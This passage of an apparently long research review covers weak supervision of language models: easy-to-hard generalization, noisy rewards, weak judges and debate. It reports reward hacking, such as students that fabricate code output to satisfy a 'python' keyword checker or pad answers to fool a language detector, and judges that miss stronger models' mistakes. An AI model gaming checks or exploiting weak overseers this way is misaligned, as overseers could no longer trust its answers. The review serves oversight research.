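The gains were largest on groups close in difficulty to the training group, shrank with distance, and sometimes turned into losses compared with the zero-shot baseline. On MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the easiest group improved on nearby groups but did much worse from about the middle of the range upwards. Training on hard questions did not reliably help with easy ones. Some groups were small (the school word problems had about 130 per group, which gives a standard error of around 4 points), and all the runs used the same random seed. But Kordi and colleagues found broadly similar patterns in seven models,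 so chance is unlikely to explain the overall result.

The disagreement is partly about what "hard" means. Kordi and colleagues found that human measures of difficulty, such as school grade, were only weakly related to what models found difficult, and in some datasets not related at all. A set of questions that are hard for people therefore includes many that are easy for a model. Suppose 40% of a "hard" test set is easy for the student, and the student gains 20 points on those questions but loses 5 on the rest. Its average on the set still rises by 5 points. In a test where GPT-4 judged which questions were easier, students generalized very well from the easiest questions, but Burns and colleagues similarly warn that noise in the ratings may have made the results look better than they were.

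If the supervisor is a person, human ratings should still set the cutoff, because they show which questions that person could label. Model ratings show how far the student then has to generalize. An experiment needs both, and a puzzle generator makes them easy to get because the experimenter can test the supervisor and the student on the same problems.

The student models also differed. Those in the 2025 study had already been instruction-tuned, so a few easy examples could probably elicit less additional ability from them than from Llama-2-70b.

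### Training a judge on the easy problems

The cutoff can apply to the problems used to train a judge instead of a problem-solver. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* trained reward models, which score solutions, on levels 1 to 3 of the MATH competition problems and used them to score attempts at levels 4 and 5. Since checking is usually easier than solving, the ability to check may carry over to harder problems than the ability to solve does.

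The simplest use of such a judge is to choose among many attempts. The student solves a problem repeatedly, the judge scores each solution, and the final answer with the highest total score is selected. This beat a majority vote, and the advantage was larger on harder problems. In programming, a judge and a 34-billion-parameter Code Llama model were trained on introductory problems only. The model solved 18 of 300 interview-level problems with one attempt at its most probable answer, and 32 when the judge picked the best of 16 attempts. At competition level, the number rose from one to three out of 100, which is too few to mean much.

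Training the student on the judge's scores had less effect above the cutoff. The table gives results for a 7-billion-parameter student. DPO and PPO are two common ways to train on rewards. DPO trains a model to prefer one solution over another.

| Training | Levels 1–3 | Levels 4–5 | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating solutions to easy problems | 28.2% | 12.2% | 19.8% |
| Then repeated DPO on easy problems | 42.0% | 12.2% | 26.4% |
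| Or PPO on easy problems | 42.0% | 14.1% | 27.4% |
| Or PPO on all problems, with only the judge's scores for hard ones | 45.4% | 14.9% | 29.4% |

The best method raised accuracy by 17 points on easy problems and by less than 3 on hard ones. The percentages imply that the test had 238 easy problems and 262 hard ones, so the number of hard problems solved rose from 32 to 39, which could be due to chance.

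### When the average hides failure

With DPO, overall accuracy rose from 19.8% to 26.4%, but the entire gain came from easy problems. The student went from solving 67 easy problems to 100, while the number of hard problems it solved stayed at 32. Overall accuracy would have risen even if the student had stopped solving hard problems altogether, because its total would have gone from 99 to 100.

A milder version of this happened in another run in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*. That run started from better training solutions and applied DPO to problems of all levels. The overall score rose from 28.8% to 29.2%, while accuracy on hard problems fell from 14.9% to 10.7%. The fall is 11 problems and may be noise, but someone who read only the overall score would not have known to investigate it.

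In general, if a share *h* of the test problems lies above the cutoff, and training adds *E* points below it and removes *L* points above it, the change in the average is

(1 − *h*)*E* − *hL*

The average rises as long as *h* is less than *E*/(*E* + *L*). With a gain of 10 points on easy problems and a loss of 5 on hard ones, it rises if fewer than two thirds of the test problems are hard. This is a particular danger with generated puzzles, because the experimenter chooses the mix. The same student would show an improvement on a test with equal numbers of puzzles for every size from two people to eight, and could show a decline on a test with mostly eight-person puzzles.

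Reporting accuracy at each difficulty setting avoids this issue, provided the experimenter also reports the untrained student's score at each one. Even a separate score for "hard" problems can mix those just above the cutoff with those far above it. In the chess experiment, a single score for all problems rated above 1300 would have combined the gains around 1500 with the lack of progress above 2000.

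### Correct easy solutions or flawed hard ones

A supervisor with limited time could instead attempt the hard problems and get many of them wrong. Hase and colleagues compared the two options on multiple-choice science and mathematics questions, assuming that hard labels were wrong twice as often as easy ones. When 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard ones were wrong, training on the easy labels gave better results on hard questions.

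He, Yin and Peng (2024) reached nearly the opposite conclusion for worked solutions in *Guiding Through Complexity*. They had GPT-4o-mini split each of about 42,000 hard mathematics problems into two or three easier subtasks. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the full problems or on the subtasks, replacing between 0% and 100% of the correct solutions with wrong ones. Training on full problems with 90% wrong solutions beat training on subtasks with 10% wrong solutions by about 11 points on MATH and by 16.9 points on a set of Chinese college entrance questions. On several tests, it also beat training on subtasks with no wrong solutions.

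A solution with a wrong final answer can still be mostly right. He and colleagues read 60 wrong solutions from each of several models and counted the faulty steps, excluding those that were wrong only because of an earlier mistake. They also trained students on different models' solutions to hard tasks, together with the same set of subtask solutions. In each case below, at least 80% of the hard-task solutions had wrong final answers.

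| Model that wrote the hard solutions | Faulty steps in its wrong solutions | Student's score on MATH |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 11.7% | 46.8% |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 30.2% | 31.2% |
| Command-R (March 2024) | 62.6% | 24.6% |

In a small sample, the hard solutions averaged about 13 steps. At their respective error rates, GPT-4o-mini would make one or two faulty steps in a solution of that length, and Command-R would make about eight. Used without the added subtasks, Command-R's solutions were less useful than subtask solutions alone on four of the five tests.

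This explains much of the conflict with the multiple-choice result. A wrong choice among four options, or a wrong chess move, contains no correct steps for the student to learn from. So the finding that 90% wrong answers do little harm should not be applied to puzzles where the label is only an answer.

It also may not apply to weak supervisors, for two reasons. First, GPT-4o-mini was better at mathematics than the student, so its flawed solutions may have contained reasoning that a weaker supervisor could not have written. Second, GPT-4o-mini had access to the full correct solutions to the hard problems when it wrote the easy subtasks. A supervisor that couldn't solve the hard problems might not be able to divide them up. A cleaner comparison could use a puzzle generator to produce easy and hard puzzles separately, with a model weaker than the student labeling both.

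### Correct answers with unsound reasoning

In *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries*, Chen, Zhou and Zhang (2026) used reinforcement learning with two kinds of reward to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on Knights and Knaves puzzles with three to seven people. They tested it on puzzles with two to eight people. Eight is only one more than the training maximum, a much smaller gap than in the chess experiment.

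One version of the model earned the full reward for a correct final answer in the right format. The other had to list its reasoning in small steps, each with a conclusion in formal logic and the earlier statements it relied on. A conventional program then checked every step. Its correct answers earned a reward of 1 if all the steps passed and 0.3 if any failed.

Chen and colleagues then had a larger language model judge whether the written reasoning was valid. In the table, "sound" means both the answer and the reasoning were right.

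| People | Answer reward: correct | Answer reward: sound | Step reward: correct | Step reward: sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 99.8% | 68.6% | 99.3% | 90.3% |
| 5 | 98.1% | 61.8% | 99.6% | 90.4% |
| 7 | 95.1% | 53.9% | 98.6% | 86.3% |
| 8 (not in training) | 94.3% | 47.9% | 97.4% | 80.9% |

When rewarded only for its answers, the model still solved 94% of the eight-person puzzles, but the judge found invalid reasoning behind about half of its correct answers. Invalid reasoning was also common below the cutoff. It accompanied nearly a third of the correct answers to three-person puzzles, and the share was about 43% with seven people. Someone who checked only the answers would conclude that the skill had carried over to larger puzzles almost intact.

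The soundness figures depend on the judging model, and Chen and colleagues checked only 20 of its verdicts by hand. They agreed with all ten verdicts on the model trained with answer rewards and found the judge slightly too strict in the other ten. A strict judge could make the reasoning look worse than it was, but that would not explain the advantage of step rewards, which was 33 points with eight people.

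The correct answers can't have been lucky guesses, since an eight-person puzzle has 256 possible answers. But the model may have reached an answer by a faulty argument and then checked it against the islanders' statements. Each puzzle has only one solution, so an answer that passes this check is right however the model found it. Long arithmetic chains would be a useful comparison, because their answers can't be checked this way and an uncorrected mistake in one step usually makes the final answer wrong.

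## Reinforcement learning with rewards that are sometimes wrong

The student that solved 94% of eight-person Knights and Knaves puzzles learned from a checker that graded its answers accurately. Experimenters can simulate a less reliable supervisor by randomly reversing some of the checker's verdicts, but in reinforcement learning, too, the kind of mistake can matter more than the number of mistakes.

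### What a wrong reward does

Most of the experiments below use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) or a close variant. Training compares each of the student's attempts at a problem with the rest of the group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose the student makes four attempts and only one is right. With correct rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the right attempt's advantage is 1.73 and each wrong attempt's is −0.58. If the checker also accepts one wrong attempt, both accepted attempts have an advantage of 1, so training reinforces the mistake as strongly as the right answer. If all four attempts get the same reward, the student learns nothing from them.

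Over many attempts, random mistakes partly cancel out. According to *Rate or Fate?* (2026), the direction of learning then depends on one number:

*J* = share of right attempts accepted − share of wrong attempts accepted

*J* is the share of right attempts that the checker accepts minus the share of wrong attempts that it accepts. The student improves if *J* is positive, drifts if it is zero, and gets worse if it is negative. A checker that reverses 30% of its verdicts accepts 70% of right attempts and 30% of wrong ones, so *J* is 0.4.

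A judge's accuracy alone does not determine *J*. If 10% of the student's attempts are right, a judge that rejects everything is 90% accurate, but its *J* is zero. Experimenters should therefore report how often the judge accepts wrong answers and how often it rejects right ones.

### Few problems and wrong answers

In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested how the effect of weak rewards depends on the model and the subject. They trained Qwen and Llama models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics, science and two graph tasks from Reasoning Gym. The graph tasks were Largest Island, which involves finding the size of the largest connected patch in a grid, and Quantum Lock, which involves finding a sequence of button presses that turns one number into another. The training sets ranged from 8 to 2,048 problems, though the largest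 sets for the graph tasks were smaller.

Each model trained only on problems it had solved at least once but not every time in 16 attempts, because every attempt at the other problems would earn the same reward. The smaller models never solved a graph problem in 16 attempts, so only the 7-billion-parameter Qwen and the 8-billion-parameter Llama could train on graph problems.

Rahman and colleagues tracked when each student's training reward stopped rising. They defined reward saturation as the first step at which the average reward reached 99% of its maximum. The table shows results after training with correct rewards on only eight problems. MATH-500 is a test of 500 competition problems.

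| Student | Training subject | Saturation step | Gain on MATH-500 by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Mathematics | 302 | 29.7 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Mathematics | 55 | 10.8 points |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Science | 268 | 25.3 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Science | 61 | 7.3 points |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Graphs | 150 | 21.0 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Graphs | 29 | 9.1 points |

The Llama students mastered their eight training problems sooner but improved less on the test. Rahman and colleagues conclude that the Llama models were memorising answers. In mathematics and science, Qwen did about as well with 8 problems as with 2,048, whereas Llama needed at least 512 for meaningful gains.

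In the noise experiments, the answer key was wrong for between 0% and 90% of the training problems, chosen at random. Each wrong answer was the one the student itself gave most often in 96 attempts. With up to 30% of answers corrupted, most students did nearly as well as with a clean key. Qwen kept its gains in mathematics and science with up to 70% corrupted, but on graphs it got worse at 50% corruption and above, as did Llama in mathematics and science. Llama's training reward in mathematics was almost the same however many answers were wrong, so it apparently learned wrong answers about as easily as right ones.

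Qwen's tolerance of 70% corrupted answers is less surprising given that 614 of the 2,048 problems still have correct answers and Qwen can learn mathematics from eight. Its largest training set for graphs had only 882 problems, so fewer correct answers remained at the same corruption rate.

Some of the "wrong" answers in mathematics may also have been right. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) also built its wrong answers from a model's mistakes. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) report that 16.4% of those answers were correct, because the answer key was incomplete or the checker missed an equivalent form. At that rate, a nominal corruption rate of 70% would actually be about 59%. This problem should be rarer in Largest Island, where the answer is a single whole number. That difference would make Qwen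 look more robust in mathematics than on graphs.

### Does prior exposure explain the difference?

Rahman and colleagues attribute the pattern to pretraining. Qwen was pretrained on a lot of mathematics and science, but graph tasks like these are rare in pretraining text. They also used OpenAI's o3 model to judge reasoning faithfulness, meaning whether the written steps support the final answer. In mathematics, Llama's reasoning supported its correct answers less often than Qwen's did, even though Llama's attempts were more varied.

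Faithfulness predicts robustness less clearly in the other subjects. It was high for every model in science, and about the same for Qwen and Llama on graphs. To separate the models there, Rahman and colleagues had to measure how varied the faithful attempts were. Each measurement used only eight problems, so the evidence that faithfulness predicts robustness is suggestive at best.

Their test of the pretraining explanation is stronger. They trained a base Llama model with 3 billion parameters on 52 billion more tokens of mathematical text and kept a copy without this extra training. They then fine-tuned versions of both models on 43,500 mathematics problems, either with full reasoning or with final solutions only. Finally, they trained each version using reinforcement learning with 70% of the answers corrupted.

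| | Fine-tuned on solutions only | Fine-tuned on full reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| No extra pretraining | No meaningful gain | No meaningful gain |
| Extra mathematical pretraining | Modest gain | Largest gain |

With noisy rewards, only the versions with extra pretraining improved. Fine-tuning on full reasoning mattered more in two other tests, one with eight correct problems and one that used the student's own majority answer as the answer key. These results support the view that exposure helps, but they come from one small model and one subject. The extra text may also have made the model better at mathematics, so the experiment can't separate the effect of familiarity from that of skill. A similar test on graph puzzles could use worked solutions from a puzzle generator.

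Prior exposure may also explain Qwen's 21-point gain on MATH-500 after training on eight graph problems. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which random rewards raised the same model's MATH-500 score by 21.4 points. In another study they cite, the model completed 54.6% of MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Many of the problems may therefore have been in Qwen's pretraining data. The gain could come mostly from drawing out what Qwen learned in pretraining, and little from graph reasoning. Training on the same eight problems with random rewards would show how much the correct rewards added.

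In the majority-answer test, the student has no outside supervisor. After 846 steps of training on science with the majority-answer reward, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model gave the final answer 0 to unrelated questions. In one case, it did so even though its working had reached the correct answer of 68.4 grams. Every attempt earned the full reward because they all agreed on 0.

### Wrong answers the student would never give

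Findings from other 2026 studies appear to conflict on how much noise matters. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to write short programs and rewarded it for the share of tests each program passed. Reversing all the test results for a problem 20% of the time lowered the score by less than one percentage point, with a confidence interval from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. Reversing them 30% of the time lowered it by two points. Reversing results for individual attempts did more damage, lowering the best score from 90.0% to 86.4% at a rate of only 10%.

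They redrew this noise each time the student attempted a problem, so a problem with reversed results on one pass would usually have correct ones on the next. But a wrong answer in an answer key stays wrong throughout training. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* tests this lasting kind of error. Gupta and Joshi report that the loss there averaged 1.5 points with 10% of answers wrong and 9.8 points with all of them wrong. With half of the answers wrong, none of five more advanced algorithms did better than GRPO.

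A wrong answer in the key can mislead the student only if the student sometimes gives that answer. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls a wrong label active if the student sometimes produces it and inactive if the student never does. If the key for a ten-person Knights and Knaves puzzle contains one of the 1,023 wrong assignments, chosen at random, the student's attempts will rarely match it. Nearly all of them will receive zero reward, and the student will learn almost nothing from the puzzle. If the key instead contains a mistake the student often makes, training reinforces that mistake. On a yes-or-no question, the wrong answer is nearly always one the student might give.

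Inactive labels still waste training problems. Yang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on 800 mathematics problems. Training raised its average score on six tests from 24.8% to 44.5% when a tenth of the labels were inactive, but only to 36.1% when half were.

They also found that, early in training, the student's accuracy rose about as fast on problems with wrong labels as on those with right ones, because what it learned from the correctly labeled problems carried over to the others. They used this to repair the labels, replacing a problem's label with the student's most common answer when that answer stayed the same over time and became steadily more common. With half of the labels inactive, this raised the average from 36.1% to 44.9%.

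These results show two ways in which Rahman and colleagues' corruption differs from a weak supervisor. They used the student's most common mistake as the wrong answer, and training can easily reinforce that mistake. A much weaker supervisor may make mistakes that the student seldom makes, which would mostly waste those problems. In that respect, their test may be too harsh. But they chose which problems to corrupt at random, so half of the hard problems keep their right answers at 50% corruption. A supervisor that fails on the harder half would leave none of those problems with a right answer.

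### Accepting wrong answers and rejecting right ones

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested reward mistakes that follow a pattern the student can learn. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model on Reasoning Gym sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They also had a perfect checker, so they could measure each student's true accuracy throughout.

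| Fault in the checker | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Reverses verdicts at random | Rises more slowly |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | Rises more slowly |
| Rejects right answers written in English | Rises much more slowly |
| Accepts answers close to the right one | Levels off too low |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | Levels off too low |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | Falls almost to zero |

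A student can learn to avoid false rejections. When the checker rejected answers in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to add repetitive English words that made the language detector misclassify its answers. The students still had to get the sum right to earn a reward, so their arithmetic kept improving.

False acceptances remove that requirement. When the checker accepted near misses, it was accepting almost every wrong answer by about step 50, so the student earned little extra reward for being more exact. The two keywords had different effects because of the habits that came with them. Students that opened with "Certainly" usually did the arithmetic properly. Students rewarded for "python" wrote code they could not run and made up its output, for example giving −33.054 for the sum above, when the correct answer is 79.637. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies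 of 64.3% with "Certainly" and 0.6% with "python", compared with 85.6% with a correct checker.

The checker's error rate at the start didn't predict these outcomes. Egashira and colleagues also tried accepting near misses only if they were too high, or only if they were too low. Both versions accepted fewer wrong answers at first than the version that allowed either, but the students ended up worse. Using the perfect checker on one step in ten largely prevented accuracy from levelling off too low, but preventing the collapse required using it on one step in two.

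Random false acceptances can also lower scores more than random false rejections. Gupta and Joshi report that in the coding experiments in *Rate or Fate?*, with *J* fixed at 0.3, students scored 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances. Students scored 20.8 with no errors.

In practice, imperfect checkers tend to make one kind of error more than the other. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) describes judge models that give credit for wrong solutions and rule-based checkers that reject valid ones. Gupta and Joshi report that on MATH-500, the paper's rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones. Its judge model rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, for a *J* of about 0.5. An experimenter who imitates a judge model with equal random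 error rates would miss its tendency to accept wrong answers more often than it rejects right ones.

### Generated checkers and generated answers

A supervisor that can't solve a puzzle may still be able to write a program that checks solutions. *RESYN* (He, Weir et al., 2026) compared checking with solving, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the supervisor and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model as the student. The supervisor either wrote programs to check the student's answers, wrote programs to compute a reference answer, or worked out the answer in words. The researchers did not correct any mistakes the supervisor made, and they tested the students on two collections of reasoning tasks, Big-Bench Hard and the more difficult Big-Bench Extra Hard.

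| Source of rewards | Big-Bench Hard | Big-Bench Extra Hard |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 65.9% | 11.2% |
| Generated checker | 75.2% | 14.6% |
| Answer computed by program | 74.9% | 14.2% |
| Answer reasoned out in words | 68.8% | 14.3% |

On Big-Bench Hard, generated checkers beat answers worked out in words by 6.4 points, but beat answers computed with code by only 0.3 points. Most of the advantage therefore probably came from using code rather than from checking being easier than solving. On the harder test, all three methods gave almost the same result.

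The comparison also doesn't test weak supervision, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet was far more capable than the student. A weaker supervisor might write checkers with faults that the student learns to exploit.

### Rewards from real judge models

Plesner and colleagues came closer to weak supervision by replacing their program tests with a judge model, which read the student's code and predicted whether it would pass each test. The 8-billion-parameter student scored 48.7% before training. Its best score after training was 70.4% with a 4-billion-parameter judge, 87.1% with a 30-billion-parameter judge, and 90.0% with real test results. Training with the smaller judge produced about half of the gain from real test results, and training with the larger one produced about 93%.

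Training with the smaller judge lowered the student's score by nearly 20 points, far more than reversing 30% of results at random did. This is the most direct evidence here that a weaker model's errors can do more harm than moderate random noise. But it comes from one run per judge, and the judges differed in both the number and the pattern of their mistakes. The 4-billion-parameter judge was also smaller than the student, but the comparison doesn't include a figure for how far apart the two were in accuracy at judging code.

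A puzzle generator would allow a cleaner comparison between a judge's mistakes and random ones. An experimenter could measure how often a small judge accepts wrong answers and rejects right ones at each difficulty setting, then randomly flip a perfect checker's verdicts at the same rates. If a student trained by the judge did worse than one trained on the flipped verdicts, the pattern of the judge's mistakes would explain the difference.

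A stronger judge also gave better results on tasks without a simple answer key. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), judges scored answers against lists of criteria. GPT-4o-mini agreed with a panel of reference models 76% to 82% of the time, and GPT-OSS-120B agreed 92% of the time. On an independent medical test, the student trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The student trained with GPT-OSS-120B was still improving at the end, when it reached 0.316. GPT-4o-mini was the weaker judge, but it was not necessarily weaker than the student.

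*Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) used other models to score the answers of a half-billion-parameter student. Larger scoring models generally produced better students. But even a scoring model with random weights produced a student whose answers beat the original model's 55.8% of the time, where 50% would mean no improvement. An experiment with a weak judge needs a control like this, because some of the improvement may not come from anything the judge has learned.

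A judge's reliability can also change as the student improves. Gupta and Joshi describe a judge that had no answer key and rejected 68% of wrong answers from weaker models but only 17% from stronger ones. It also rejected 49% of right answers to the hardest quarter of problems, but only 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. These figures come from fixed sets of answers, not reinforcement learning. If the same happened during training, the judge's *J* could be at most 0.68 at the start and at most 0.17 by the end. Random corruption at a fixed rate would instead keep *J* constant.

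## A weaker model judging a stronger one's answers

*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested direct checking, in which a judge reads a finished answer and accepts or rejects it. In the experiment, 15 models judged one another's answers, making 225 pairs. The judge was far stronger than the model it was judging in some pairs and far weaker in others, so the experiment shows how checking changes with the capability gap. One judge rejected 68% of wrong answers from weaker models but only 17% from stronger ones. Studies of debate, in which two models argue in front of the judge, have compared only a few gaps each.

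### Checking finished answers

Fourteen of the 15 models were open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and the other was GPT-4o. They answered 2,347 mathematics problems, 1,196 college-level knowledge questions, and 901 questions on reasoning in ordinary language, which included logic exercises. Each model attempted each problem 64 times, and Zhou and colleagues measured difficulty by the average solve rate across all the models. The judges then evaluated eight answers per problem from each model, four right and four wrong where possible. They had no answer key and wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict.

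Judges accepted more of the right answers when the problems were easier, but difficulty did not predict how many of the wrong answers they rejected. The judges' written reasoning suggests why they rejected right answers to hard problems. A judge often solves the problem itself and compares the two answers. In one problem, two people each have a bag with one ball in each of five colours. The first person moves a random ball to the second bag, and the second person then moves a random ball back. The chance that the bags match again is 1/3, because the second bag briefly holds six balls, two of them the same colour. One model answered 1/3, but the judge, GPT-4o, got 1/5 and rejected the answer. On hard problems, 39% of GPT-4o's wrongful rejections contained a mistake of this kind.

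A judge that works this way loses the advantage of checking over solving, and it can do worse than guessing. Suppose a question has three options and the judge always picks a wrong one. It rejects every right answer, and it accepts a wrong answer whenever the other model has made the same mistake, which happens half the time if the mistakes are random. The judge is therefore correct on 0% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones, an average of 25%, while a coin toss would average 50%. Zhou and colleagues use this to explain why judges did worse than chance on the hardest questions about ordinary-language reasoning.

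On problems of medium difficulty, balanced accuracy, the average of those two rates, rose steadily with the judge's own solve rate. On hard mathematics problems, it levelled off at about 65%, and on some very easy problems, it still differed by about 10 points between two judges that both solved nearly everything. Experimenters therefore can't infer a model's judging accuracy from its solving accuracy, even though the two usually rise together.

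Two reasoning models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, behaved differently from the rest. When they reasoned at length before giving a verdict, they accepted more right answers on easier problems and also rejected more wrong ones. With such judges, changing the difficulty setting may change both rates.

### Why stronger models' mistakes are harder to catch

The drop from 68% to 17% comes from mathematics, where Qwen2.5-72B judged wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B. Qwen3-32B is smaller than the judge but better at mathematics. Zhou and colleagues made this comparison only on problems that every model got wrong at least once, so the two sets of mistakes came from the same problems. They saw a similar decline with nearly all the judges and in all three subjects, and also when they changed the judges' instructions.

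Weaker models make mistakes that a judge can notice without solving the problem. One question asked for the chance that two numbers, each picked at random from the first six primes, have an even sum. Llama-3.1-8B correctly stated that 2 plus an odd prime is odd, but later contradicted this by counting those sums as even, and concluded that an even sum was certain. Stronger models are more likely to miss a case early and then reason consistently from there. Zhou and colleagues used another model to classify about 99,000 wrong answers and found that contradictions, basic arithmetic errors and missing final answers became rarer as the answering model's ability rose.

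Part of the drop may come from the judge and student belonging to the same model family, since Qwen2.5-72B was judging another Qwen model when it caught only 17% of the mistakes. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) reports that judges tend to favour solutions that resemble their own reasoning, and that checking usually helps more when the judge comes from a different family. Similarity can't be the whole explanation, because the decline also appears with other judges. But an experimenter who widens the capability gap by choosing a larger student from the judge's own family could also be making the student's reasoning more similar to the judge's.

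### When accepted answers improve and the judge gets worse

Someone who looks only at the answers a judge accepts could miss this decline. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of right answers and rejects 60% of wrong ones, and the student is right half the time. The student then improves until it is right 90% of the time, but its remaining mistakes are subtler and the judge rejects only 30% of them. The table shows how the judge sorts 100 answers from each version of the student.

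| | Student right 50% of the time | Student right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 45 of 50 | 81 of 90 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 20 of 50 | 7 of 10 |
| Share of accepted answers that are right | 69% | 92% |
| Share of rejected answers that are wrong | 86% | 25% |

Accepted answers are far more reliable with the better student, even though the judge misses 70% of its mistakes instead of 40%. This is almost entirely because the better student makes fewer mistakes. It gets 90% of its answers right, and accuracy among the answers the judge accepts is only 2 points higher, compared with a gain of 19 points for the weaker student. The judge's rejections are also much less useful with the better student, because three out of four are false alarms.

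The judge's contribution is easier to see in odds:

odds that an accepted answer is right = odds before judging × (share of right answers accepted / share of wrong answers accepted)

The judge's acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is right by 0.9/0.4, or 2.25, for the weaker student and by 0.9/0.7, or about 1.3, for the stronger one. This factor does not depend directly on how often the student is right, so we can use it to compare judges fairly across students. Even if Qwen2.5-72B accepted every right answer, its factor would be 3.1 for Llama-3.1-8B and only 1.2 for Qwen3-32B.

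Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern when they used GPT-4o to filter answers to 181 moderately easy mathematics problems. Before filtering, Gemma2-9B was 10.3 points less accurate than Gemma2-27B. Among the accepted answers, the difference was 2.5 points. But filtering raised the accuracy of the much better Qwen3-4B only from 93.8% to 95.4%. As judges of strong models, GPT-4o and the far weaker Qwen2.5-7B gave similar results because neither helped much, with gains of at most about 10 points.

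### What debate is supposed to add

Debate is meant to help a judge that can't find the mistakes itself. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in 2018, hoping that a debater with the right answer could point to the flaw in an equally capable opponent's case. The judge would then have a much smaller question to answer than the original.

Arithmetic chains show how much a critic could help. Suppose the student submits an answer to a 40-step problem. A judge working alone redoes the calculation and accepts the answer only if the results match. A judge with a critic checks only the step the critic disputes, which is the faulty step if there is one and a correct step otherwise. The table gives the judge's balanced accuracy, assuming that its errors are independent, that it checks a step as reliably as it carries one out, and that two wrong calculations never agree.

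| Judge's accuracy on one step | Redoing all 40 steps | Checking the disputed step | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 98% | 99.9% | 2 |
| 99% | 83% | 99% | 16 |
| 95% | 56% | 95% | 39 |
| 80% | 50% | 80% | 30 |
| 60% | 50% | 60% | 10 |

Debate helps most when the judge is neither very good nor very poor, because a very good judge hardly needs the critic and a very poor one can't settle even a single step. If real debates work this way, the benefit should rise and then fall as the judge gets weaker. The calculation gives an optimistic estimate of the benefit, however, because a critic that wants to win could pick whichever correct step the judge is most likely to misjudge.

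### Judges that lack information and judges that lack skill

Early debate experiments with language models mostly used one reading task, in which the debaters could see a story and the judge could not. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended debate to nine tasks, with 128 two-option questions from each. Gemini 1.5 Pro played both debaters. The judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which gave four capability gaps between debaters and judge, including one of zero.

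In three of the tasks, the judge couldn't see the article that contained the answer. The debaters could see it and quote from it, and a program checked whether each quotation was real. All the judges except Gemma 7B did better with a debate than alone, but every judge did best when it read the article itself. These tasks therefore show that debate can pass on facts, but they provide little evidence about a supervisor that has all the facts and can't follow the reasoning.

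In five other tasks, the debaters and the judge had the same information and differed only in skill, and the benefit of debate mostly disappeared. The ninth task used images.

| Judge | Debate compared with answering alone, skill tasks |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No clear difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Worse |

A gain only in the middle is what we would expect from the arithmetic example, but the evidence for it is a single result for GPT-3.5, which would not be statistically significant after the usual correction for four comparisons. Kenton and colleagues also suggest that these models had little practice at judging debates, because their training had mostly been in answering questions directly.

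In PrOntoQA, one of the skill tasks, a program generates logic problems that list facts and rules, such as "Fae is a cat", and ask whether a conclusion follows. The judge had to choose between a correct proof and a version in which a program had swapped "is" and "is not". Kenton and colleagues read 12 debates in which Gemini 1.5 Pro, the strongest judge, chose the wrong proof. In 11 of them, the cause was the judge's own faulty logic, and the losing debater had often identified the flaw correctly. Twelve debates are a small sample, and the judge was the same model as the debaters, but the finding suggests that a better critic would not have been enough.

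The study also compared debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer while the judge asks it questions. Debate gave better results on both the information and the skill tasks when the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. That version of consultancy is an easy baseline to beat, since the judge hears only one side and that side is often wrong. In a more realistic version, the consultant argued for the answer it believed, which was right 84% of the time on skill tasks. The judge tended to agree with it, whether it was right or wrong.

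Letting an opponent reply helped the judge catch more wrong answers, but also led it to reject more right ones. If a student is right 84% of the time, a judge that always agrees makes 84 correct decisions out of 100. If debate helps the judge catch half of the 16 wrong answers but also leads it to reject eight of the 84 right ones, it still makes 84 correct decisions. On skill tasks, the weaker judges were less accurate overall with debate than with consultancy. Someone who cares more about missed mistakes than about false alarms might still prefer debate.

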